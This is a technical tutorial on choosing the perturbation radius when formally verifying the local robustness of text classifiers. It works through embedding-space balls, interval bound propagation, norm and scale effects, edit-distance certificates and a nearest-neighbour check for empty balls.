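# Choosing the Perturbation Radius in Local Robustness Verification of Text Classifiers

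## What local robustness verification asks of a text classifier

Local robustness verification means trying to prove that a trained classifier gives the correct label to every point within a chosen distance of a test input. It is part of formal verification, the field concerned with proving properties of hardware and software instead of testing them on samples. Most of the work concerns images, where a pixel change too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) surveys the studies that apply the method to text, the earliest of which date from 2019.

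The chosen distance is the perturbation radius, written ε, and the points within it form the ball around the test input. A ball contains infinitely many points, so testing them one by one cannot cover it. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with an image of a handwritten eight. A strong search with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts found no errors within ε = 0.1 of the image, but exhaustive search found an image in that range that the network classified as a two.

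Verification is appealing for text because people can phrase the same request in many ways. Casadio and colleagues study two cases in which a missed phrasing matters. A chatbot may have to recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because proposed laws would require it to disclose that it is a machine. It may also have to recognise medical questions so that it can avoid giving medical advice. A proof over a region would cover phrasings that no test set contains, provided that their vectors fall inside the region, which depends largely on the radius.

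### The encoder and the classifier head

A text classifier of this kind has two parts. An encoder E, usually a large pretrained network, maps a sentence s to a vector E(s), its embedding. A classifier head N maps the embedding to one number per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest number. The full classifier computes N(E(s)).

The encoder in Casadio and colleagues' experiments is Sentence-BERT, a transformer that places sentences of similar meaning near one another. The head is much smaller, with 30 inputs, a layer of 128 units and two outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, includes a sentence-classification task of similar size called safeNLP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists safeNLP with 30 inputs and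 about 4,000 parameters, alongside an image network with 138 million.

In this set-up the verifier analyzes only the head, N, and the ball lies in embedding space around E(s). (Other studies draw balls around word embeddings and verify a larger part of the network.) The same division occurs outside text. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) deals with a system in which Python code processes a time series before a neural network classifies the result. No formal tool could handle the Python stage, so the team approximated the set of its possible outputs by an envelope and checked the network over that. The verifier found a histogram inside the envelope that the network puts in the wrong anomaly class. Because the envelope is an approximation, this result does not by itself establish that any disturbed time series produces that histogram.

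A certificate, meaning a proof that every point in a region receives the required label, therefore gives a conditional guarantee for text. If the embedding of a new sentence s′ lies within ε of E(s), the classifier gives s′ the label required for s. The proof does not bound how far the embedding moves when the text changes. Swapping two letters might shift it by 0.02 or by 0.2, and the certificate for N would be the same. If s′ is already known, running the encoder gives the distance, but running the head as well gives the label directly. The certificate therefore adds information only about sentences that nobody has tried yet, and judging whether those meet the condition requires evidence about the encoder.

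*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) treats the encoder's movement as a separate property and measures it in two ways. The first is the largest distance that E(s) moves under a declared list of edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms and harmless typos. The second is the smallest distance it moves under edits that change the meaning, such as a negation or a different quantity. A radius can include all the meaning-preserving edits and exclude all the meaning-changing ones only if the first distance is smaller than the second. Stability alone is not enough, because an encoder that maps every text to the same vector is perfectly stable, yet no head could classify its outputs differently.

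### The property, with the correct label in it

Let y be the correct label of s, and write N_y(x) for the head's output for class y at the point x. The property is:

for every x with ‖x − E(s)‖ ≤ ε, and for every other class y′, N_y(x) > N_y′(x).

The double bars stand for a distance, which in this section is the maximum norm, the largest difference in any single coordinate. The ball is therefore a cube with sides of length 2ε. The next section covers the choice among distances.

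Many papers state a weaker property, which requires only that the label stay the same as at the centre. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues give this as the standard definition in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). A classifier can meet it while being wrong. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri point out in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2018) that only a constant classifier, one that gives every input the same label, has a guaranteed margin around every point of the space. They therefore measure astuteness, the fraction of examples on which a classifier is both correct and robust at a given radius. A property that requires the correct label also demands both.

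Even then, a useless head can pass verification if the test points are all from one class. Casadio and colleagues verify regions around sentences of the positive class only, reasonably, because "everything else" has no common meaning to draw a region around. But a head that answered "medical" to every query would pass on all the medical regions at any radius. Their head does not do this, since its test accuracy on the medical data is 94.49%, but a verification result should still be reported with the accuracy on both classes.

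### Six sentences in two dimensions

Real embeddings have too many coordinates to follow by hand, so the six-sentence example uses an invented data set with two coordinates per sentence. Three sentences are medical queries (M1 to M3) and three are other queries (O1 to O3). The linear head computes the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 and labels a point medical when the score is positive.

| Sentence | Embedding | Score | Exact radius |
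|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | (0.80, 0.70) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| M2 | (0.84, 0.72) | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| M3 | (0.60, 0.58) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| O1 | (0.30, 0.20) | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| O2 | (0.36, 0.22) | −0.42 | 0.21 |
| O3 | (0.46, 0.42) | −0.12 | 0.06 |

All six labels are correct. The last column gives the maximal safe radius, the distance from the sentence to the nearest change of label, and for a linear head it follows in a few lines. Write the score as w·x + b, and move x by a vector δ whose coordinates are each at most ε in size. The score changes by w·δ. To push it down as far as possible, every coordinate moves by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The sum in brackets is ‖w‖₁, so a positive score stays positive exactly as long as ε‖w‖₁ is smaller than it. The same holds with the signs reversed for a negative score, and so

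maximal safe radius = |score| / ‖w‖₁.

Here both weights are 1, so ‖w‖₁ = 2 and each radius is half the absolute value of the score. The property holds for every ε below the radius. At the radius, one corner of the cube touches the line where the score is zero.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A head with a hidden layer has no such formula, and a verifier has to bound its output over the whole ball. The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for every unit through the network, layer by layer. It is easy to follow by hand on M3 at ε = 0.05. Let the head now have three hidden units:

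h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(2x₂), with the score h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 1.

ReLU, the most common activation function in this literature, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since h₁ − h₂ always equals x₁ − x₂, the score is still x₁ + x₂ − 1 wherever x₂ is not negative. We therefore know in advance that the maximal safe radius of M3 is 0.09 and that the property holds at 0.05.

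Gowal and colleagues give the rules for each step. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b maps the midpoint μ of a box to Wμ + b and its half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. The cube around M3 has midpoint (0.60, 0.58) and half-widths of 0.05.

| Unit | Midpoint ± half-width before ReLU | Interval before ReLU | Interval after ReLU |
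|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.02 ± 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 |
| h₂ | −0.02 ± 0.10 | −0.12 to 0.08 | 0 to 0.08 |
| h₃ | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 1.06 to 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.26 |

The lowest score that these intervals allow is 0 − 0.08 + 1.06 − 1 = −0.02. Because this lower bound is negative, the proof fails, even though the true minimum over the cube is 0.08. The bound is loose because it combines values that cannot occur together. h₂ reaches 0.08 only where x₂ = 0.63, and h₃ falls to 1.06 only where x₂ = 0.53. At ε = 0.04 the same sum is +0.02 and the proof succeeds. On this head, the interval method certifies M3 at radii below 0.045, which is half the true limit.

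When a head has two outputs, bounding each separately and then subtracting the bounds ignores what the outputs have in common. Gowal and colleagues avoid this slack by merging the last linear layer with the difference between the outputs before computing the bounds. The remaining slack is a tradeoff for speed, as the whole computation takes about as long as running the network twice.

Another way to remove the slack is to split the problem. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, h₂ is zero and h₁ is x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₁ is zero and h₂ is x₂ − x₁. In both halves the score is the linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1, whose minimum over the cube is 0.08, which completes the proof. Branch-and-bound verifiers compute bounds in the same way, and where the bounds are inconclusive, they split a ReLU unit into its two linear pieces and try again. A layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ combinations of pieces. Good bounds usually eliminate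 most of them early, but this is not guaranteed.

Verifiers can be complete or incomplete. Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never certify a false property. A complete verifier also always reaches a decision if it can run for long enough. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks only. An incomplete verifier, such as interval propagation on its own, cannot reach a decision when its bounds are too loose. Its approximations let it scale to larger networks but can also prevent a decision on small ones.

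A run on one ball can end in three ways:

- **Proved.** No point of the ball receives a wrong label.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier has found a point in the ball with a wrong label. For M3 at ε = 0.10, the corner (0.50, 0.48) has the score −0.02 and is one.
- **Unknown.** The bounds were too loose or the time ran out. The property may be true or false.

A negative lower bound does not identify a particular x as a counterexample, so tools also search for one. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for counterexamples by following gradients, then tries to prove robustness with incomplete bounds. If the proof fails, it returns "unknown".

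Published results use other terms for these answers, which can mislead. The competition's queries each describe a counterexample, so "unsat" is the good answer because it means no such point exists, while "sat" is the bad one. Casadio and colleagues similarly define "true" to mean that some point meets the query, but a few lines later they say that incomplete verifiers return "true" or "unknown", where "true" has to mean that the proof succeeded. Readers should check whether a paper's query describes a counterexample or the property to be proved before relying on a reported figure.

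A property reported as "proved" may also not hold for the deployed network, because most proofs assume exact real arithmetic and the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, both correctly under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required each counterexample's input to lie exactly inside the region and re-ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. They concede that any check depends on the implementation for points extremely close to the boundary. One entrant, SobolBox, returned "unsat" based on sampling and optimisation, which its own description calls high-confidence but unsound, so that answer is not a certificate.

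### The verified share

The verifier gives one answer for each ball. Results for a data set are usually summarized as the verified share, the percentage of regions that the verifier certified, which Casadio and colleagues call verifiability. They score a region 1 if the verifier can prove the property and 0 otherwise, so a counterexample and an "unknown" count the same. Gowal and colleagues similarly counted an image as open to attack when their solver ran out of time and a looser fallback also failed.

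The verified share is therefore a lower bound on the share of regions where the property holds. On the six sentences at ε = 0.05, the exact share is 100%, since the smallest radius in the table is 0.06. Interval propagation on the same three-unit head and cubes halves every radius, so it certifies M1, M2, O1 and O2 at 0.05 but fails on M3 and O3, giving a verified share of 67%. The relative gap can be much wider in practice. On the medical cubes at ε = 0.05, Casadio and colleagues report 5.00% with the incomplete verifier ERAN and 37.96% with the complete verifier Marabou.

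A low share can therefore mean that the radius is too large, the head is fragile or the verifier is weak. Only counterexamples can distinguish a weak verifier from the other two causes, and for text even a counterexample needs further checking.

### The embedding gap

Most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, because there are only finitely many strings of a given length and the encoder maps them to isolated points in a continuous space. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. The problem hardly arises with images, because every grid of pixel values is an image. In general, there is no way to invert the encoder to find the text that a given point represents.

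The gap affects proofs and counterexamples differently. A certificate remains valid for any sentence in the ball, and the empty space around that sentence only makes the proof harder. A counterexample, however, may be a point that is not the embedding of any text. The corner (0.50, 0.48) proves that N violates the property for M3 at ε = 0.10, but it shows only a possible problem for users until someone finds a query whose embedding lies near that corner on the wrong side of the line.

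The volume of a ball does not indicate how many sentences it contains, because sentences are not spread evenly through the embedding space. In 30 dimensions, a cube with ε = 0.05 has a volume of 10⁻³⁰ and one with ε = 0.005 has a volume of 10⁻⁶⁰, but this factor of 10³⁰ cannot be used to estimate how many more sentences the larger cube contains. That estimate requires embedding actual sentences and checking which fall inside each cube.

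Casadio and colleagues also use the term for a second problem, in which the encoder puts sentences of different meaning close together. They asked a language model to rephrase a message in which the user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". One rephrasing was a question about whether the listener enjoys having a conversation with someone. It shares most of its subject with the original but is no longer about whether the listener is a human or a machine. If its embedding falls inside the verified ball, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will label it incorrectly.

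### Two ways a radius goes wrong

A radius can be too small to be useful or too large to make sense. A radius that is too small is called trivial, a term that covers two separate faults.

A verification result can be uninformative for two reasons. First, the balls may be empty, meaning that they contain no embedded sentence from the data set except their centres. A certificate for an empty ball adds little to the observation that the classifier labels the centre correctly. Second, almost any accurate classifier might pass, in which case a high verified share does not distinguish a robust head from an ordinary one.

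The two faults, an undemanding test and balls that contain no other written sentences, often occur together. At ε = 0.005 on the medical data, Casadio and colleagues used ERAN to certify 97.86% of the cubes for a head with no robustness training. Those cubes contained 10 of 11,209 reworded medical sentences. But each fault can occur without the other, as the six sentences show. At ε = 0.05 the ball around M1 contains M2, yet almost any head that separates the medical queries from the others would pass there, because separating them does not require a boundary near M1. At ε = 0.10 the ball around M3 is empty, yet the linear head fails on it.

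A radius is meaningless if it is so large that the balls include texts whose correct label differs from the centre's. At ε = 0.20, the cube around M3 contains O3, which is not a medical query, so the property requires the head to label O3 as medical. An accurate head must therefore fail, and a certificate at this radius would prove that the head mislabels O3.

Afzal and colleagues found the same thing in images, at radii that researchers commonly use. Some of the counterexamples that a leading verifier produced for handwritten digits looked like the digit the network had named, so the network's answer was defensible. They first used a group of other classifiers to pick out such cases, then checked the results for one network at ε = 0.03 by eye. By their tallies, 79 of 695 counterexamples were of this kind, or about 11% (the paper prints 12.86%). A person can see from a picture of a digit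 that the demand was unreasonable, but an embedding can't be inspected this way, so the evidence for text has to come from labelled sentences near the ball.

Whether a radius is meaningless depends on the texts, their correct labels, and where the encoder puts them, while the maximal safe radius depends on the head. M3's maximal safe radius of 0.09 therefore does not show that 0.09 is a sensible radius to demand or that 0.10 is an unreasonable one. A user who sets ε just below the point where proofs begin to fail has measured the head but does not yet know anything about which sentences the balls contain.

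## Choosing the space and the distance in which the radius is measured

Choosing a value for ε first requires deciding what it measures. Researchers have defined the radius as a distance from each word's vector, a distance from the vector of a whole sentence, or a number of edits to the text itself. These choices give different guarantees, and a radius in one space generally does not convert into a radius in another.

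### Word vectors and synonym sets

Many text networks assign each word a fixed vector and represent a sentence as the sequence of its word vectors. The simplest region lets each vector move by up to ε, so it covers any replacement word whose vector lies within ε of the original. But word vectors mostly reflect the contexts in which words occur, and "good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so a region around one may well contain the other.

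Word-level studies therefore usually replace the ball with a synonym set, an explicit list of the words that may stand in for the original. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, took their lists from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and filtered them by part of speech. *SAFER* (2020) uses a threshold instead. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, after an adjustment that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.)

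*SAFER* also links words through chains in which each word is a synonym of the next. The cosine threshold of 0.8 applies to each link rather than to the whole chain. It allows an angle of about 37° per link, so the words at the ends of a two-link chain can be about 74° apart, with a cosine of only 0.28.

Short synonym lists also make the proof feasible. Interval propagation starts from a box at each word position, and if any word may replace any other, each box must span the whole vocabulary. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the boxes then cover every sentence of the same length, so no useful classifier can pass. Synonym sets shrink the boxes, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) used these smaller boxes to cover all combinations of allowed replacements at once. When an attacker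 chose the replacements, the accuracy of normally trained models fell to 8% on IMDB film reviews and 41% on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Training against the interval bounds raised both figures to 75%.

A box still allows every word to change at once. To limit the number of substitutions to δ, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used a tighter shape, a simplex. If x is the vector of the original sentence and p₁, p₂, … are the vectors of all sentences that differ from it by one allowed substitution, the simplex has corners at x + δ(pᵢ − x). The vector of a sentence with δ substitutions at different positions is x plus the sum of the δ corresponding differences pᵢ − x, which is the average of δ of these corners. The simplex therefore contains every sentence with up to δ substitutions, so there is no need to list them.

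The list can be long even for short texts. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found 2,951 variants of "you've seen them a million times" with up to three typos, counting only typos that hit a neighbouring key. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, a normally trained character-level model had 10.3% accuracy under an exhaustive check of up to three typos, compared with 73.1% for a model trained on the simplex bounds. The simplex training lowered accuracy on clean text from 79.8% to 74.2%. For up to three synonym replacements, it raised accuracy under the exhaustive check by less, from 69.8% to 76.5%.

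Unlike a certificate for a classifier head, a word-level certificate includes the encoder in the proof, which runs from the word vectors to the label. Another advantage is that every combination of listed words is an actual string. However, the verifier has to handle the whole network, and the guarantee covers only substitutions from the list, so it doesn't apply to a question with its words reordered or a word added.

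### Sentence vectors

A ball around a sentence embedding can contain paraphrases that synonym substitution cannot produce. Casadio and colleagues give "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" as two ways of asking the same thing. The questions differ in length and share only the word "a", so no synonym set connects them. A good sentence encoder may still place them close enough for one ball to contain both. However, a person cannot inspect the contents of a ball as they can a synonym set.

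### Why a bare ε has no meaning

For a radius between embeddings, the number itself depends on the units. Let *a* be any positive number. Multiply every embedding by *a*, and divide the weights W of the head's first layer by *a*. On the rescaled embedding, the first layer computes

(W/a)(a·x) + b = Wx + b,

which is what it computed before. All later layers receive the same values, so every sentence keeps its label and its scores. But all distances between embeddings have grown by a factor of *a*. The old head gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius ε around E(s) exactly when the new head does so throughout the ball of radius aε around a·E(s). The maximal safe radius has therefore also grown by a factor of *a*.

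With *a* = 10, the medical query M3 of the six-sentence example moves from (0.60, 0.58) to (6.0, 5.8), and both weights drop from 1 to 0.1. The score is still 0.18 and the classifier behaves identically on every query, but the maximal safe radius rises from 0.09 to 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9. The same ε also covers different sentences. M1 and M2 were 0.04 apart and are now 0.4 apart, so a cube with ε = 0.05 around M1 used to contain M2 and now contains only M1.

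Rescaling the embeddings and the radius together does not change the ratio of the radius to the distances between embeddings. The radius is 1.25 times the distance from M1 to M2 both before rescaling, when it is 0.05, and afterwards, when it is 0.5. A paper that reports a radius should therefore also report distances between texts in its data, measured in the same norm and on the same embeddings. Many sentence encoders output vectors of length 1, which fixes the scale, but ε is still not comparable between two encoders because one may place sentences much closer together than the other.

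Rotating the embeddings, as principal component analysis can do, may also change the radius under the maximum norm. Rotating the head's weights to match keeps all labels and straight-line distances the same, but the maximum-norm ball is a cube aligned with the axes, so it covers different points after the rotation. Rotating the embeddings of the six sentences by 45° gives the linear head the weights √2 and 0, and raises the maximal safe radius of M3 under this norm from 0.09 to 0.18 / √2, about 0.127. Standardising the coordinates stretches them by different factors, which changes the shape of the ball under either norm, so no single factor converts the old radius to the new one. ε should therefore refer to the embeddings as the head receives them, after any rotation or rescaling.

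### Norm and dimension

So far the distance has been the maximum norm, which suits verifiers because the points within a given radius form a box. The main alternative is the Euclidean norm, or ordinary straight-line distance. The difference is slight in two dimensions but grows with the number of dimensions, so in an embedding space the same radius can allow much larger perturbations under the maximum norm than under the Euclidean norm.

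A corner of the cube differs from the centre by ε in each of the m coordinates, so its Euclidean distance is √(mε²) = ε√m. To judge how far that is, it helps to convert distance into cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = u·u − 2u·v + v·v = 2(1 − cos),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The threshold of 0.8 in *SAFER*, for instance, corresponds to a distance of √0.4, about 0.63, between unit vectors. For cubes with ε = 0.05, the conversion gives:

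| Dimensions | Distance from centre to corner | Cosine of two unit vectors that far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 384 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 768 | 1.39 | 0.04 |

Carrying ε = 0.05 from a 30-dimensional experiment to a 768-dimensional one makes the robustness requirement much stricter, because the distance from the centre of an ℓ∞ ball to its corners grows with the dimension. Two unit vectors that far apart point in nearly the same direction in 30 dimensions but are almost at right angles in 768, which for most encoders would mean unrelated texts.

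The corners of the larger cube need not be embeddings of any text, so this does not show that the cube contains unrelated sentences. An encoder that outputs unit vectors cannot produce most of these corners, because they have the wrong length. Around a unit vector in 768 dimensions, their average squared length is 1 + 1.92, so a typical corner has a length of about 1.7.

If two m-dimensional embeddings are a Euclidean distance d apart, their maximum-norm distance lies between d/√m, when all coordinates differ equally, and d, when only one coordinate differs. For example, two unit-length sentence embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are a Euclidean distance of 0.45 apart. In 768 dimensions, their maximum-norm distance lies between 0.016 and 0.45, so a cube with ε = 0.05 around one may or may not contain the other. A table of cosine similarities is therefore not enough to set the radius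 of a cube, and the distances have to be measured in the norm that the verifier will use.

A robustness proof for one norm implies a weaker guarantee for another. A proof for a cube with half-width ε also covers the Euclidean ball of radius ε, which lies inside the cube. A proof for a Euclidean ball of radius 0.05 in 768 dimensions covers only a cube with half-width 0.05/√768, or about 0.0018.

### Counting edits to the text

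The third option defines the region by counting edits to the text instead of measuring distance between vectors. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. The units may be characters or words. Adding "so" to the front of "is this rash serious" gives a word-level Levenshtein distance of one. A Hamming certificate doesn't cover the new text at any radius, because the two texts differ in length.

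When the radius is small and each word has a short list of replacements, no verifier is necessary, because running the complete classifier on every allowed text proves the property for the encoder and the head together. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) observes that for a fixed radius the number of texts to check grows only polynomially with the length of the text. A 20-word query with five alternatives per word has 4,851 versions within two substitutions, counting the original, and about 52 million within five.

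For unrestricted edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, instead bounds how much one character edit can change the margin, which is the difference between the score of the correct class and that of another class. Dividing the margin by this bound, a Lipschitz constant, and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the label. If the margin is 2.6 and an edit can change it by at most 1, two edits cannot change the label. The bound multiplies the size of the character embeddings by the size of the weights in each layer, so the factor *a* from the rescaling argument cancels out and the edit radius does not depend on the choice of units.

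Keeping the Lipschitz constant small lowers the network's accuracy. On SST-2, a two-class version of the film-review sentences, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained ordinary networks to accuracies of 86% to 89% but could certify none of their predictions. The versions they built to have a small Lipschitz constant reached at most about 70% accuracy. The method covers convolutional networks but not transformers, which in general have no finite Lipschitz constant.

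*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applies randomised smoothing to RoBERTa, a large transformer. The system makes thousands of copies of the text, deletes each word in each copy with probability p, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. If an attacker substitutes r words, the deletion removes all r of them with probability pʳ, leaving the copy as it would have been without the attack. Each class's share of the vote can therefore shift by at most 1 − pʳ, and the winner stays ahead if its lead over the runner-up exceeds 2(1 − pʳ). Insertions and deletions shift the shares by no more than substitutions do, so the radius holds for Levenshtein distance in words. Because the system estimates the vote shares from samples, each certificate holds with 95% confidence. It applies to the voting system, not to RoBERTa on its own.

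*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to a language model that can be accessed only through queries. It replaces words with synonyms, whereas CERT-ED deletes them, and it certifies against substitutions only. The table lists the results side by side. The LipsLev percentages are the share of test texts that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies, using the version of the network that did best at two edits.

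| Method and model | Edits | Data set | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipsLev, one-layer convolutional network | Characters, Levenshtein | AG-News (news topics) | 38.80% at 1 edit, 13.93% at 2 |
| | | SST-2 (sentiment) | 18.69% at 1, 1.83% at 2 |
| | | Fake-News | 91.33% at 1, 75.33% at 2 |
| | | IMDB (sentiment) | 28.73% at 1, 6.80% at 2 |
| CERT-ED, smoothed RoBERTa | Words, Levenshtein | AG-News | Median radius 2 |
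| | | IMDB | Median radius 2 |
| | | Spam-assassin (spam) | Median radius 6 |
| | | LUN (unreliable news) | Median radius 6 |
| | | SatNews (satirical news) | Median radius 8 |
| CluCERT, ChatGPT-3.5 | Words, Hamming | SST-2 | Mean radius 1.58 |
| | | AG-News | Mean radius 3.51 |
| | | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mean radius 1.16 |

These radii can't be ranked against one another, because some count words and others count characters, and some are medians while others are means. Substituting one word may take six character edits. The CluCERT figures need more caution than the others. The method first uses a language model to shorten the input to its most important words and measures the radius on the shortened text, so changing one word in the original could change several words in the shortened version. It draws replacement words from a pool built around WordNet, then groups the altered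 texts by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. The theorem limits how far the vote can drift when all altered texts are counted, but the algorithm applies that limit to the filtered texts. That step would need a proof before the radius could be treated as a guarantee.

A radius in vector space can guarantee almost no robustness to word edits. Text-CRS certifies robustness to word reorderings combined with bounded shifts of the word vectors. When Huang, Marchant and colleagues restated its certificates as a number of arbitrary word edits, the radius was zero for any text longer than two words.

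### An integer radius needs calibration too

A small edit distance does not guarantee that two texts deserve the same label, although edits seem easier to judge than embedding distances. "A great film" and "a dreadful film" differ by one word and deserve opposite labels, so robustness at radius 1, with any word substitution allowed, requires the classifier to mislabel one of them. Changing a single character can also reverse the meaning, as in "it is now safe to drive" and "it is not safe to drive", so even the smallest possible edit radius can be meaningless. Huang, Marchant and colleagues acknowledge this problem for sentiment, which can depend on a single adjective, but expect it to be less serious in fake-news detection, where the evidence is spread over the text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, still treats edit distance as a "syntactic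 surrogate" for preserved meaning.

This is why work on word substitution restricts the allowed replacements. The meaning of the radius depends mostly on that restriction. A radius of three substitutions is a modest demand if the replacements come from a strict synonym list, but it may be an absurd one if they can come from the whole vocabulary. Synonym lists also contain errors. In one pair that flipped a classifier in the experiments of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, a film "fails loudly" in the original and "fails aloud" in the variant. The label should not change, but few people would write the second phrase.

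The length of the text also matters, because a radius of 6 is a very different requirement in a 270-word article than in a ten-word query. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the AG-News texts they could certify at one edit averaged 259 characters, while the rest averaged 228, probably because one character changes less of a long text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues make use of this by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts, and report mean certified radii more than 50% higher on average than with a fixed deletion rate.

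A published radius can partly reflect the method's settings. In CERT-ED, the winning class's lead in the vote cannot exceed 1, so pʳ must stay above one half. With 90% deletion (p = 0.9), this caps the radius r at 6 for every text, however robust the classifier is. The medians for Spam-assassin and LUN, both obtained with 90% deletion, are at this cap. The vote was therefore nearly unanimous on at least half of the texts in each dataset, but the medians don't establish whether a seventh edit would have changed the prediction.

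Edit distance is even more limited for short queries. Turning "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?" takes five word edits, but five edits can also turn a four-word question into any text of five words or fewer, by substituting all four words and adding a fifth. A Levenshtein ball large enough to include that rewording would therefore require the classifier to give the same label to "What time is it?" Edit distance suits typos and small manipulations of longer texts. To cover free rewording of short questions, the radius has to be measured between sentence embeddings, where it can be interpreted only after measuring the distances between actual sentences.

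## Checking with nearest neighbours whether the balls are empty

The simplest such measurement is the distance from each test sentence to the nearest other sentence in the data. If that distance is larger than ε, the ball around the test sentence is empty, and a certificate at that radius would cover no other sentence in the data. The check needs only embeddings and labels, so it can be done before training a classifier head or running a verifier.

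### The procedure

1. Embed the training and test texts exactly as the head will receive them, including any rotation, rescaling or reduction of dimensions.
2. Remove exact duplicates, comparing vectors as well as strings. Casadio and colleagues left changes of letter case out of their typo tests because these did not change the embedding. With such an encoder, "Are you a robot?" and "are you a robot?" are two strings with one vector.
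3. Keep near-duplicates, such as sentences that differ only by a typo or a full stop, but mark them.
4. For each sentence whose ball the verifier will check, compute the distance to every other sentence in the verifier's own norm. Store the smallest distance to any sentence and the smallest distance to a sentence with the same correct label.
5. Plot two quantities against ε: the share of balls that contain at least one other sentence, and the median number of other sentences per ball.

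The stored distances are enough to compute the first curve. A ball stops being empty when ε reaches the distance from its centre to the nearest neighbour, so the share of non-empty balls at any ε is the share of nearest-neighbour distances that are at most ε. The median number of sentences per ball requires a count for each ball. This median stays at zero until half the balls contain a sentence, so a high percentile, such as the 90th, is also useful when a few balls hold hundreds.

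For the six-sentence example, the maximum-norm distances are:

| Sentence | Nearest sentence | Distance | Nearest of the same class | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M2 | 0.04 | M2 | 0.04 |
| M2 | M1 | 0.04 | M1 | 0.04 |
| M3 | O3 | 0.16 | M1 | 0.20 |
| O1 | O2 | 0.06 | O2 | 0.06 |
| O2 | O1 | 0.06 | O1 | 0.06 |
| O3 | M3 | 0.16 | O2 | 0.20 |

These distances give the following points on the curves:

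| ε | Non-empty balls | Balls with another sentence of the same class | Median number of other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| 0.17 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 |

At ε = 0.01 every ball is empty, and a verified share of 100% would cover only the six sentences themselves. At 0.07 four of the six balls contain another sentence, and the contents of the balls do not change between there and 0.16. Radii of 0.07 and 0.15 therefore cover the same collected sentences, but the linear head satisfies the property on five sentences at 0.07 and on four at 0.15. Where the curve is flat, a larger radius makes the property harder to prove without covering any more of the data.

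The two class columns start to differ at 0.17. By then every ball is non-empty, but the only neighbour in M3's ball is O3, and vice versa, and these two sentences have different correct labels. On a curve that ignores labels, this would look like an improvement. The distance to the nearest sentence of another class sets a separate limit, which the next section covers.

### Searching in the verifier's norm

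Software for searching embeddings usually ranks neighbours by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, so the nearest sentence it returns may not be the nearest under the maximum norm.

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. The angle between O3 and M1 is 1.2° and the angle between O3 and M3 is 1.6°, so a cosine search returns M1 as the nearest neighbour of O3. Under the maximum norm, however, M1 is 0.34 away from O3 and M3 is only 0.16 away. Someone who measured only the distance to M1 would report the ball around O3 as empty at about twice the correct radius.

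A Euclidean ranking can be wrong too. Suppose sentence A differs from a test sentence by 0.06 in one of 30 coordinates, and sentence B differs by 0.02 in all 30. Their Euclidean distances from the test sentence are 0.06 and 0.11, so the search returns A. Under the maximum norm, the distances are 0.06 and 0.02. A cube with ε = 0.05 around the test sentence therefore contains B, but it seems empty because the search returned A, which lies outside it.

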